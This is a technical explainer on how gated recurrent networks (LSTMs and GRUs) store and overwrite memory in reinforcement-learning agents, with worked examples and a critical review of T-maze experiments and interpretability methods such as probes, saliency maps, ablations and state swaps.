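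A GRU has no such setting, and its state stays between −1 and 1. A single unit can still encode a count, for example by halving its value at each event, but after 20 events the readout would have to distinguish one millionth from half a millionth. Weiss and colleagues note that the unit also cannot reverse this operation, so counting back down takes a second unit. They add that the GRU's gates would have to sit at precise intermediate values, which are harder to find and maintain. They trace the limit to the tied gates, because an LSTM whose input gate always equals 1 − f also cannot count without bound in a single cell.

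Weiss and colleagues then trained ten-unit networks to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. A counter solves this by adding one for every a, subtracting one for every b and checking for zero at the end. The training was supervised, with no reward.

The LSTM was accurate up to n = 256, and plots of its cells clearly showed it counting. The GRU failed inside its training range, accepting strings with one extra b whenever n was above 38. On 1,000 random strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. On a harder version with three letters, the LSTM scored 98.6% and the GRU 86.9%.

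The LSTM's counter eventually drifted because its gates were not fully open. In Weiss and colleagues' illustration, if each *a* adds 0.99 and each *b* subtracts 0.98, the count is off by one after 100 pairs.

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. An LSTM on a real computer also has finitely many states, but in 32-bit arithmetic one cell can count to about 16.7 million before adding 1 stops changing it. A GRU policy can still learn to count over the range it meets in training, so the difference should matter most when a task requires a long tally or counts beyond that range.

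### What the reset gate adds

The hand-built GRU unit has no recurrent weight, so its candidate does not depend on the old memory and its reset gate has no effect. In units where the candidate does depend on the old memory, the reset gate can remove that memory's influence on the candidate.

Hiding a value from the candidate does not erase it. Suppose unit A holds a cue for a later junction, and unit B has to record something about the current observation. A reset gate of 0 on A keeps the cue out of B's candidate, and an update gate of 0 on A preserves the cue. At the next step A's reset gate can open again and B can use the cue. (In PyTorch's form of the GRU, B's own reset gate does the hiding.)

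*Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) argues that the GRU's update and reset gates are partly redundant. When the update gate favours the candidate state, it already gives more weight to the current input, which is much of what a reset achieves. In a GRU trained on speech, a supervised task, the average values of the two gates rose and fell together over time. The thesis therefore removes the reset gate, and notes that the network can still retain long-term memory because the update gate alone sets how much of the old state to keep.

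This argument holds when every new input replaces the old content, but it is weaker when an input modifies that content. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) separate these cases formally in *ALER*. They treat each observation as a function that turns the old correct answer into a new one. An observation calls for retention if the function leaves the answer unchanged, for rewriting if the new answer does not depend on the old one, and for "experience fusion" in all other cases. In their Rune T-Maze, a rune in the corridor can swap the correct turn, and the agent can work out the new turn only if it still remembers the cue.

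One GRU unit can both rewrite and invert. Let q be 1 on a step with an invert rune and 0 otherwise, and set

$$z_t = \sigma(-6 + 12(p_t + q_t)), \qquad r_t = \sigma(6 - 12p_t), \qquad \tilde h_t = \tanh\big(3(\text{cue}_1 - \text{cue}_2) - 4\,r_t h_{t-1}\big)$$

Suppose the unit holds 0.97, meaning "left". At a rune, both gates are open, the candidate is tanh(−3.87), and the unit flips to about −0.99, meaning "right". At a new cue, the update gate opens and the reset gate closes, so only the cue determines the candidate. If the reset gate were stuck at 1, a second "left" cue would give tanh(3 − 3.87), or about −0.70, and the unit would wrongly store "right".

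An LSTM has no reset gate. Its candidate depends on the memory that the output gate passed on one step earlier, before the new cue arrived, so the LSTM cannot use the cue to keep old memory out of the candidate. Larger cue weights can compensate for this, since weights of 8 instead of 3 would make the cue outweigh the old value.

In practice, LSTM policies trained with PPO often failed to learn the invert rule. Shchendrigin and colleagues placed the rune in 80% of episodes, and the LSTM's success rate was 0.84. When they added a second rune that had no effect, all five training runs scored 0.78. A policy that remembers the cue, ignores the runes and always turns the opposite way would score about 0.8. The identical scores suggest that the runs settled on this shortcut, although the paper does not test for it. The LSTM reached 1.00 on a more complex rule, in which one rune cancels the next,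 so its lower scores here are probably due more to training than to limits on what an LSTM can store.

### The Endless T-Maze experiments

In the original Endless T-Maze study, Shchendrigin and colleagues trained policies with PPO on chains of 1, 3, 5 or 10 corridors. Corridors were either exactly 5 or 10 steps long or had a random length up to one of those limits. An episode succeeded only if the agent got through every corridor, so guessing succeeds 50% of the time with one corridor, 12.5% with three and 0.1% with ten.

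The comparison included the LSTM, three other memory designs, and a network without memory. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a matrix and learns which entries to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer, which looks back over stored activations from earlier steps. The table gives success rates for the longer corridors.

| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
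|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Always 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Always 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random, up to 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
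| Random, up to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With corridors of up to 5 steps, the LSTM scored 1.00 in every setting. FFM also scored 1.00 when the corridor length was fixed, but with random lengths its score fell from 0.92 with one corridor to 0.00 with ten.

Random corridor lengths make the task harder for a memory that fades at a fixed rate. Suppose such a memory adds +1 or −1 for each cue and multiplies its content by k at every step. If corridors can be as short as two steps, older cues must lose at least half their weight every two steps for the sign of the total to always match the newest cue. This requires k below about 0.71, and at that rate only about 3% of a cue is left after ten steps. A gated cell avoids this trade-off because its content fades by only 0.25% per step in the corridor and is almost completely erased at the next cue.

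Shchendrigin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, suggesting that the key factor is an adaptive way of forgetting, such as the LSTM's learned forget gate. To test the role of gates, they compared an ungated recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, all trained with PPO on fixed-length corridors. They then varied the number and length of the corridors.

The ungated network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU handled changes in the number of corridors and, to a limited degree, changes in length. The LSTM performed best on new lengths, which Shchendrigin and colleagues take as evidence that adaptive forgetting matters. But a GRU's update gate also forgets adaptively, so the gap between the two gated networks must come from something else, such as the LSTM's separate gates, its output gate or its training settings.

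The study compares whole architectures without measuring their gates, and its training settings differ greatly between agents. According to the supplement to the journal version, all the agents trained for 2 million steps, but the LSTM updated its weights after every 2,048 steps (nearly 1,000 rounds of data), while FFM and SHM updated theirs after every 65,536 (about 30 rounds). The LSTM's bonus for random exploration was also 100 times as large as theirs. Shchendrigin and colleagues tuned each agent separately, which may justify some of these differences, but a low score for FFM or SHM could reflect training as much as memory.

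The reported standard error also doesn't fit the stated number of runs. The study reports ten training runs per setting and gives the LSTM a success rate of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.31, but ten success rates that average 0.69 cannot have a standard error above about 0.15. Three runs would fit if two were perfect and one was near zero. The LSTM's dips with fixed lengths may therefore come from one or two failed runs.

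The preprint and the journal version have the same table of results but rank the agents differently. The preprint puts SHM third and GTrXL fourth, and the journal version reverses them. Both put the LSTM first.

The follow-up work on ALER shows that rewriting doesn't require LSTM-style gates. Shchendrigin and colleagues added S5, a state-space model, to the comparison. It scored 1.00 in all eight settings with random lengths and at least 0.80 with fixed lengths. S5 has a gated activation between its layers, but no forget gate that an incoming cue can shut. Its later layers can sort recent cues from old ones and amplify a cue that has faded to 3%. The comparison is again not quite even, because S5 trained for 6 million steps, three times as many as the original agents.

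The follow-up also shows that trained LSTMs behave very differently from the hand-built cell. The success rate of an LSTM trained on ten corridors of 10 steps fell below 0.5 when the corridors were 20 steps long, and to zero at 30 steps. The hand-built cell would still hold 93% of the cue after 30 steps. Because all ten turns have to be right, a success rate of 0.5 corresponds to about 93% correct turns if errors are independent, but a rate near zero implies many more wrong turns. The trained gates may depend on the position input, which the hand-built cell ignores. In a longer corridor, that input changes more slowly and takes values that did not occur in training.

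Shchendrigin and colleagues propose ALER, an agent that adds a slot memory to an LSTM. Each slot follows the GRU's tied update rule, with one gate value for the whole slot, and the write gates of all the slots add up to 1. ALER kept a success rate of 1.00 at 30 steps.

Probes on ALER's LSTM show that replacing a cue can leave a trace of it. In 50-step corridors, a probe could recover the previous corridor's cue from the hidden state with 99% accuracy, even when the current cue was held fixed. This does not necessarily mean the LSTM failed to erase the old cue, because the hand-built cell would give the same result. After a "right" cue, that cell holds −0.990 if the previous cue was "left" and −0.995 if it was "right", and a probe can learn to tell these values apart. A probe for the previous cue, trained on 20-step corridors, dropped to chance at 50 steps, while a probe for the current cue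 still scored 95%. The current cue therefore has a stable code that a readout can use across corridor lengths, unlike the previous cue.

The hardest tasks in the original study, the Color-Cubes, provide no evidence about gates. The agent searches a grid for cubes of a given colour while other cubes teleport at random. It sees the colours only when it gets a new target or a cube moves. On the medium and extreme versions, with three cubes, every agent scored 0.00.

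Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that agents fail these tasks if their memory can only forget. But in the medium version, the agent receives the positions and colours of all the cubes with each teleport, so it could replace its whole map every time. The LSTM also reached only 0.52 on the trivial version, which has one cube and needs no rewriting, while FFM, SHM and GTrXL reached 1.00. Training problems and memory limits could explain the zeros equally well.

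### Reading the gates of a trained policy

An earlier paper, *Crossmodal Attentive Skill Learner* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018), directly measured the gates of a reward-trained policy. It trained an LSTM agent on a small mining game with pictures and sound. Gold ore requires a pickaxe and iron ore a shovel. The two ores look identical to the agent but make different sounds when it is near, so it has to store the sound and then pick the tool. The reward is 10 for the right tool, −10 for the wrong one, and −1 for each step. An attention layer weights the sound and the picture before they reach the LSTM.

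Omidshafiei and colleagues plotted the average forget and input gates over one episode. They also estimated how much the sound, the picture, the previous hidden state and the bias contributed to each gate.

1. Write the gate's input as a sum of four terms, one each for sound, picture, hidden state and bias.
2. Remove one term, m, and recompute the gate to get $\hat f_m$.
3. Take the size of the change, $|f - \hat f_m|$.
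4. Repeat for each term, then divide each change by the sum of all four. The result is that term's share.

The input gate works the same way. The hand-built LSTM cell provides a simple check because the cue and the bias are the only two terms. At a cue, the forget gate is 0.0025. Removing the cue term would raise it to 0.9975, and removing the bias would lower it to nearly 0, so the cue's share is 99.8%. On a blank step, the cue term is already zero, so the bias's share is 100%.

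In the mining game, the sound contributed almost nothing to either gate until the sixth step, even though the attention layer was already giving it weight. When the agent heard the ore at step six, the average forget gate dropped and the average input gate jumped. The sound was the main contributor to both changes, and its contribution then returned to zero. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe this as a major overwriting of memory, and the hand-built cell would produce the same pattern at a new cue.

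The averages cover all the cells, so they are consistent with several other explanations. If the average forget gate fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a third of the cells could have lost everything while the rest kept 90% of their value, or every cell could have kept 60%. The cells with low forget gates may not be the ones with high input gates, so the network could be erasing some cells and adding to others. A single cell that stores the ore type could also switch completely without visibly changing the average of a large network.

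An open input gate writes almost nothing if the candidate is near zero. The forget gate's effect also depends on other parts of the cell. Fan and colleagues trained an LSTM on a supervised memory task and found that its forget gate values rose on uninformative inputs. They warn that the average forget gate value alone does not determine whether the state survives, because the input gate, the candidate and the output gate also matter. They therefore also measured how much the hidden state changed, and found smaller changes on uninformative inputs than on informative ones.

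The shares always add up to 1, so a term can have a large share of a negligible change. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a term opened or closed the gate. When two strong terms push a gate the same way, removing either one barely moves it, so both look unimportant. Multiplying each cell's forget gate by its old value, and its input gate by its candidate, would show what that cell kept and what it wrote at step six.

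## How memory reaches the action, and how to test which parts of it matter

An LSTM's output gate limits how much the stored content can affect the action, because the readout receives h = o ⊙ tanh(c) rather than c itself. If a cell holds the value 2 and its output gate is 0.05, the readout receives 0.05 × tanh(2), or about 0.05. That value then has almost no effect on the current action, even though the LSTM has stored it almost perfectly.

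A closed output gate also keeps a cell from affecting the other cells. In the standard LSTM, the next step's gates and candidates depend on h, not c, so the cell can affect only its own next value, through the forget gate. Older LSTMs with peephole connections are an exception, since their gates take c as a direct input.

Even when the output gate is fully open, the readout receives the tanh of the cell value. A count of 3 arrives as 0.995 and a count of 4 as 0.999. It is therefore easy to read out whether the count is above, at or below zero, but not how far above zero it is.

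A GRU has no output gate, so the readout has to keep a stored fact from affecting the action too early. The one-unit GRU that solves the T-maze holds the cue throughout the corridor, and a readout weight of 10 pushes the agent to turn at every step. A full policy therefore needs a second unit that detects the corridor observation and raises the score for "forward" above the score for either turn.

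### One term per cell

When the readout is linear, an action's score splits exactly into one term per cell:

$$\text{score}_a = b_a + \sum_i w_{a,i}\, o_i \tanh(c_i)$$

Here $w_{a,i}$ is the weight from cell i to action a, and $b_a$ is a bias. For example, if two cells have c = (2, 2), o = (0.9, 0.05) and weights (1.5, 3), the first contributes 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.964, or about 1.30. The second contributes 3 × 0.05 × 0.964, or about 0.14, although it holds the same value and has twice the weight.

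Only differences between scores affect the action probabilities. A cell that adds 5 to every action's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a cell's effect on the choice between two actions depends on the difference between its weights for them. Suppose 1.5 and 3 are the cells' weights for north minus their weights for south, and the biases cancel. The probability of going north is then σ(1.30 + 0.14), or 81%.

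Now suppose both cells keep their values for some steps, and the output gates change to (0.05, 0.95).

| | Term of cell 1 | Term of cell 2 | Chance of north | With cell 1 removed | With cell 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 1.30 | 0.14 | 81% | 54% | 79% |
| Later step | 0.07 | 2.75 | 94% | 94% | 52% |

A test confined to the first step would rank cell 1 as nine times as important as cell 2, even though cell 2 alone determines the direction at the later step. An LSTM in the T-maze could behave this way if its output gate were closed in the corridor and open at the junction. To find this kind of memory, the experimenter has to change a cell and then let the episode run until the remembered fact should matter.

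The split also covers only each cell's direct effect on the score. A cell that was exposed earlier may have shaped what other cells now hold, and its term does not include that influence. Many policies have layers between the memory and the scores, and in those policies the terms add up to the next layer's input instead of the score.

### Probes

To train a probe, an experimenter runs the policy, records its activations, labels each record with the quantity of interest, fits a classifier or regressor on some episodes and tests it on others. Researchers have used probes to look for beliefs and for the states of small automata in recurrent networks. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can decode, but the policy may not use it. At the first step of the example above, a probe on c would recover the content of cell 2 without error, although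 that cell barely affects the action.

A powerful probe can also learn much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this and applied it to ELMo, a language model trained without reward. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorizing which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

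A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have learned almost any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

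Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

Low selectivity leaves the question open because the probe may have exploited features unrelated to the task, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out. The control can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model, and the probe scored 74.48% on a random-tag task. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe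 can learn random labels. If the activations make each word easy to identify, much of the control score comes from the activations rather than the probe.

The same problem is worse in small reinforcement learning tasks. Bakker's T-maze has only two cues, so a random two-way labelling either matches the real labels, reverses them or gives both cues the same label. None of these is a useful control. In a large maze, each position could get a random label, but those labels would also be easy to read from the memory of a policy that tracks its position. A network with random weights, fed the same observations, is often a better baseline because it shows what can be read from memory before any learning.

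Decoders can also recover much information that a network hardly uses. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, trained decoders to recover earlier letters from the memory of GRUs and LSTMs that predict text, a task without reward. In a GRU trained on Shakespeare, the decoders recovered past occurrences of "q" relatively well, although the GRU predicted "q" poorly. The reverse was true for "y". The decoders generally had at least as many parameters as the recurrent layer they read, so by Hewitt and Liang's argument, high recall is hard to interpret without a control.

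### Gradients and saliency

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much an action's score changes per small change in a pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read and used perturbations instead. They studied Atari agents trained by reinforcement learning, each with a 256-unit LSTM between its vision layers and its readout. For one frame at a time, they blurred a small patch around a pixel, ran the policy again and took half the squared change in the action scores as that pixel's saliency.

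In Pong, the agent's choice as the ball approached depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the game's fully predictable movements, which require little attention to each frame. Their test blurs the current frame but leaves the LSTM's memory of earlier frames intact, so the map shows what the new frame adds to what the agent already remembers. A pale region can therefore mean that the object is irrelevant or that memory already covers it.

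They tested the memory separately by shrinking the whole cell state by 1% at each step and measuring how far the action probabilities moved. In Pong and Breakout, the effect peaked just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Changing a saturated cell by 1% is also a poor way to measure its contribution. Cell 1 in the example holds 2. Shrinking it to 1.98 lowers its term by about 0.002, while removing it lowers the score by 1.30. If the cell held 0.5, its term would be only 0.62, but a 1% change would have nearly three times the effect it has at 2. Gradients have the same problem because tanh is almost flat at 2.

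In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers and found that only three had further experimental evidence. They then tested claims of their own by changing the state of the game. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often highly salient, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Altering the score in four different ways lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course each time, so it could not predict the effect on behaviour.

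Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their agents had no memory, but they expect parts of the method to carry over to recurrent agents. They don't expect this of repeated changes within one episode, because a recurrent agent can remember earlier changes.

### Tracing a decision back to earlier frames

Gradients can also run backwards through the memory to observations the agent received long before. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built this into a set of ten games. For a decision at step n, they compute the gradient of the action values Q with respect to each earlier observation $o_t$, and divide its size by the total over the whole episode:

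$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat s_n, a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat s_n, a) \rVert_1}$$

Here $\hat s_n$ is the memory's output at step n, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Rescaling time in each episode to run from 0 to 1 and averaging δ over many episodes gives the recall density, which shows which parts of an episode the final value estimate is sensitive to.

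Each game has one version that shows the full state and another that hides part of it, with the same images, actions and rules. In the full version, the correct value depends only on the current frame, so any sensitivity to earlier frames is an error. Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including a GRU, mainly by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. The first two-thirds of the episode contributed substantially to the final values in every game and for every memory type, even though a direct connection let the agents bypass their memory. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing.

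To check whether smearing has consequences, they then added noise to a single past frame in recorded episodes. This changed the relative action values, and sometimes the preferred action, much later. Shuffling the first few observations had similar effects, which rules out the vision layers as the only cause. Their examples for this step use a linear recurrent unit and a transformer, so the evidence for the GRU is the gradients.

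The two versions of each game also separate the value of memory from its costs. The observability gap is the memory agent's score on the full version minus its score on the partial version. The memory bias is the memory agent's score on the full version minus the score of an agent without memory on the same version. The definitions imply that

score on the partial version = memoryless score on the full version + memory bias − observability gap.

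A simplified GRU and a Gated Delta Net, another recurrent design, scored almost the same on the partial versions, 0.471 and 0.469. The Gated Delta Net's gap was 0.090 smaller, but its bias was 0.091 worse. It recovered the hidden state better, but adding the memory hurt it more in other ways, such as by making training harder, and this cancelled the advantage. The scores alone don't show either difference. The bias was negative for all seven memory types.

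Recall density can overstate memory, but it can also understate it, because it relies on gradients, which measure the effect of small changes to an observation. For example, a latch is a unit that restores its value to about ±0.957 at every step. If a latch holds a cue, it multiplies small changes by 0.58 per step, so after 50 steps the gradient with respect to the cue is about two parts in a trillion. Recall density would attribute almost none of the decision to the cue, even though replacing the cue with its opposite would reverse the turn.

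### Removing the stored state

Ablation tests whether the policy needs its memory. The timing is important, because the current observation also reaches the readout through h.

1. Before step t, set the stored state to zero. In an LSTM this means both the old hidden state and the old cell state.
2. Run the memory update on the present observation, which gives a new state that reflects this observation alone.
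3. Compute the action and compare it with the action of the intact policy, at this step and over the rest of the episode.

Setting h to zero after the update would also erase the current observation, so performance would collapse even in a policy that never used its memory.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) ran a graded version of this test on a policy trained with a form of PPO. The policy is a three-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer. It controls a blind agent that moves through 3D copies of real houses towards a goal, such as a point 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. At each step the agent receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and its heading, but it has to find the walls by bumping into them.

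The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses it had never visited. Wijmans and colleagues then limited its memory to the last k observations by starting the LSTM from a zero state at each decision and running it over only those observations. With k = 1, the agent had only the present observation, and its success rate fell to nearly zero. Performance rose with k up to about 1,000 steps, over which the agent covers 89 metres on average.

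The result shows that the policy uses information from hundreds of steps back, but it overstates how much memory the task requires. Starting an LSTM from zeros in the middle of a house puts it in a state that rarely occurred in training, since zeros normally mean that the episode has just begun. Wijmans and colleagues also trained new agents with memory limited to a fixed number of steps, and these did better than the original agent under the same limit. But even with 256 steps, the largest limit that was feasible to train, the new agents did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

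Smaller ablations are harder to interpret. If two cells hold the same cue, removing either one may change nothing, and testing cells one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. A common shortcut is to remove only the direction that a probe has found. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested this in transformers that predict closing brackets, a task without reward. A probe could read distance from a few dimensions, but the network did not rely on that information. Removing those dimensions left the predictions intact, while removing the same number of random dimensions did considerable damage.

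An ablation can also do little damage when the state does matter. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied Mamba, a state-space model, again without reward. Near the output, removing the probe's direction or as many as 32 of the state's main dimensions did little damage. But replacing the whole state at the point of prediction almost completely restored a prediction that a corrupted input had spoiled. The state carried the information the prediction needed, but it was spread too widely for a small ablation to remove. Training a new probe after the ablation is a useful check, because if the new probe still succeeds, the information is still there.

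### Swapping and editing the state

In a swap, the experimenter records the memory from one episode, the donor, and writes it into another, the recipient, at a step where both agents receive the same observation. If the memory holds the cue, the recipient should act on the donor's cue. An edit sets only part of the state, such as one cell or one direction, to a chosen value.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses GRUs rather than LSTMs for such experiments because a GRU has a single state to intervene on and an LSTM has two. Intervening on only one of the LSTM's states can produce a false negative. For example, the hand-built LSTM cell for the Endless T-Maze has recurrent weights of zero, so its next cell state c depends only on the old cell state and the new observation. Swapping c in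 the corridor would therefore reverse the turn at the junction, but swapping the hidden state h there would have no effect on it.

Experimenters often score a swap by its recovery. *Refit the Probe* defines it as

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where ℓ is the score of the correct answer in the run with the swap, in the run with the wrong memory and in the run with the right one. In the one-unit GRU, the log-odds of going north are 10h. With h = 0.68 in the donor and −0.68 in the recipient, a full swap takes them from −6.8 to 6.8, and r is 1. Setting h to 0 gives r = 0.5. That might look like half a memory, but the cue is entirely gone and the agent is guessing.

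*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which used swaps on transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, notes that replacing a whole state can transfer several properties at once. In a navigation task, a donor's memory may hold the goal, the agent's position and the time elapsed, and any of these could cause a change in behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that a swap can succeed even if the swapped part is not the only cause, and can fail even if that part is relevant. It recommends combining swaps with ablation and with control swaps of unrelated states. For the T-maze, a good control is a donor with the same cue as the recipient, which should leave the turn unchanged.

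The network can also undo a change to its memory. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies with reinforcement learning on mazes and video games, then let each one repeat a task over several episodes without resetting its memory. The hidden state settled into a closed loop and quickly returned to it after being disturbed. In such a policy, an edit may have no lasting effect even if the edited part matters, so the experimenter has to check that the change is still there when the action depends on it.

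Editing one part of the state can still show more than swapping the whole state, because it tests a claim about where a particular fact is stored. Researchers have compared editing single channels with editing along probe directions in an LSTM that plays Sokoban.

### A memory transplant between two agents

Wijmans and colleagues also transplanted their blind agent's memory into a different network. They let the first agent walk from a start S to a goal T and saved its final hidden and cell states. A second blind agent with the same architecture then started at S with those states as its initial memory and had to reach T. The second agent had its own weights, trained with PPO for this task. The first agent received no gradients or rewards from the second, so it could not learn to store anything for the second agent's benefit. Both agents were tested in houses they had not seen before.

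The agents were scored on path efficiency, which is 100% for the shortest possible route and 0% for a failure. The first agent scored 62.9%, compared with 46% for a simple wall-following algorithm that knows in advance which way to turn at each obstacle. The second agent scored 85.0%, about as high as the best agents with cameras.

The fairer comparison is with two control groups of second agents. One group started with an empty memory, and the other received the memory of an LSTM with random weights that had been moved along the first agent's path. Neither control did better than the other, and the real memory beat both by 13 points. The controls must therefore have scored about 72%, nine points above the first agent. Part of that difference exists because the test leaves out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, and the first agent scores about 66% on the rest. So the transplanted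 memory accounts for roughly 13 of the 22 points in the headline comparison.

The second agent mostly cut out the first agent's detours and crossed ground the first agent had never touched. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of the episodes, with an average length of 101 steps. On episodes where the first agent had done poorly, the second agent's path lay on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path. When the second agent had to walk back from T to S, it did equally well, and its path lay 0.55 metres away. With its position and heading sensors switched off, it could still often complete trips of up to 5 metres.

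The team then trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final memory, marking each spot within 2.5 metres of the agent's path as free or blocked. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of the random LSTM, where 100% is a perfect match. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Some of this knowledge must lie in the decoder, which had learned what houses look like.

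Another decoder predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. It made larger errors for positions on detours, which suggests that the memory does not retain the detours. That would help explain the shortcuts, since a second agent cannot repeat a detour that is missing from the memory.

A linear probe on the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision. The agent has no collision sensor, so the LSTM must have compared the intended move with the actual one. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compare these results with 50% for random guessing, but if collisions are rare, always answering "no collision" would also beat 50%.

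These experiments show that reward alone led the LSTM to store spatial information that another network can use. They are weaker evidence of how the first agent uses that information, because the second agent learned to read the memory, as a probe does, and may use content that the first agent's own readout ignores. The memory-budget test shows that the first agent depends on its distant past, but it doesn't show that the agent depends on a map.

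Results for agents with depth cameras were mixed. The decoder's overlap score was slightly lower with the trained memory than with the random one (40.1% against 42.9%), but its accuracy averaged over free and blocked space was higher (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that an agent that can see has easier solutions than storing a detailed map.

### When a linear probe misses what is there

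Csordás and colleagues found GRUs that violate an assumption behind linear probes and most edits, that a network stores each fact along its own direction in the hidden state. They trained the GRUs with supervision, not reward, to read a sequence of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat it. The hidden state at the end of the input must contain the whole sequence. Networks of all sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, learned the task with at least 95% accuracy.

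They first looked for a separate set of directions in the hidden state for each position in the sequence. They learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced one position's dimensions with those from another sequence and checked whether the GRU repeated the original sequence with only that symbol changed. In a second version, they looked for directions that store pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of edits that worked.

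| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for single symbols | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Directions for pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled by position ("onion") | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The update gates suggested how the small networks handled memory. In the largest network, groups of units closed their gates sharply at different positions, so each group held a different symbol. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together.

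When a GRU unit's update gate closes gradually, earlier symbols can keep more weight than later ones. Suppose the candidate is +1 for symbol A and −1 for symbol B, and the update gate is 1, then 0.1, then 0.01 for three successive symbols. After the third step, the first symbol has a weight of 1 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, the second has 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and the third has 0.01. The sequence A, B, B leaves the unit at 0.891 − 0.099 − 0.01 = 0.782.

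The network can read the sequence back one layer at a time. The value is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 0.891 leaves −0.109, so the second is B. Adding 0.099 leaves −0.01, so the third is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. Each symbol keeps the same direction at every position, and only its magnitude changes. The GRU receives each symbol it has just produced as its next input, which helps it subtract that symbol before reading the next one.

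A linear probe on this one unit can decode the first symbol perfectly from the unit's sign. A single threshold classifies at most six of the eight sequences correctly for the second symbol and at most five for the third, which is not far above chance. Yet the unit encodes all three symbols, and the network can recover each exactly.

In the real 64-unit networks, both a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers failed to decode the sequence in one pass. Probes that decoded one symbol at a time and fed each answer back succeeded, and one designed for the onion code reached about 98%. Using a more powerful probe, the usual remedy, was not enough, because the probe also had to follow the order in which the network reads its memory.

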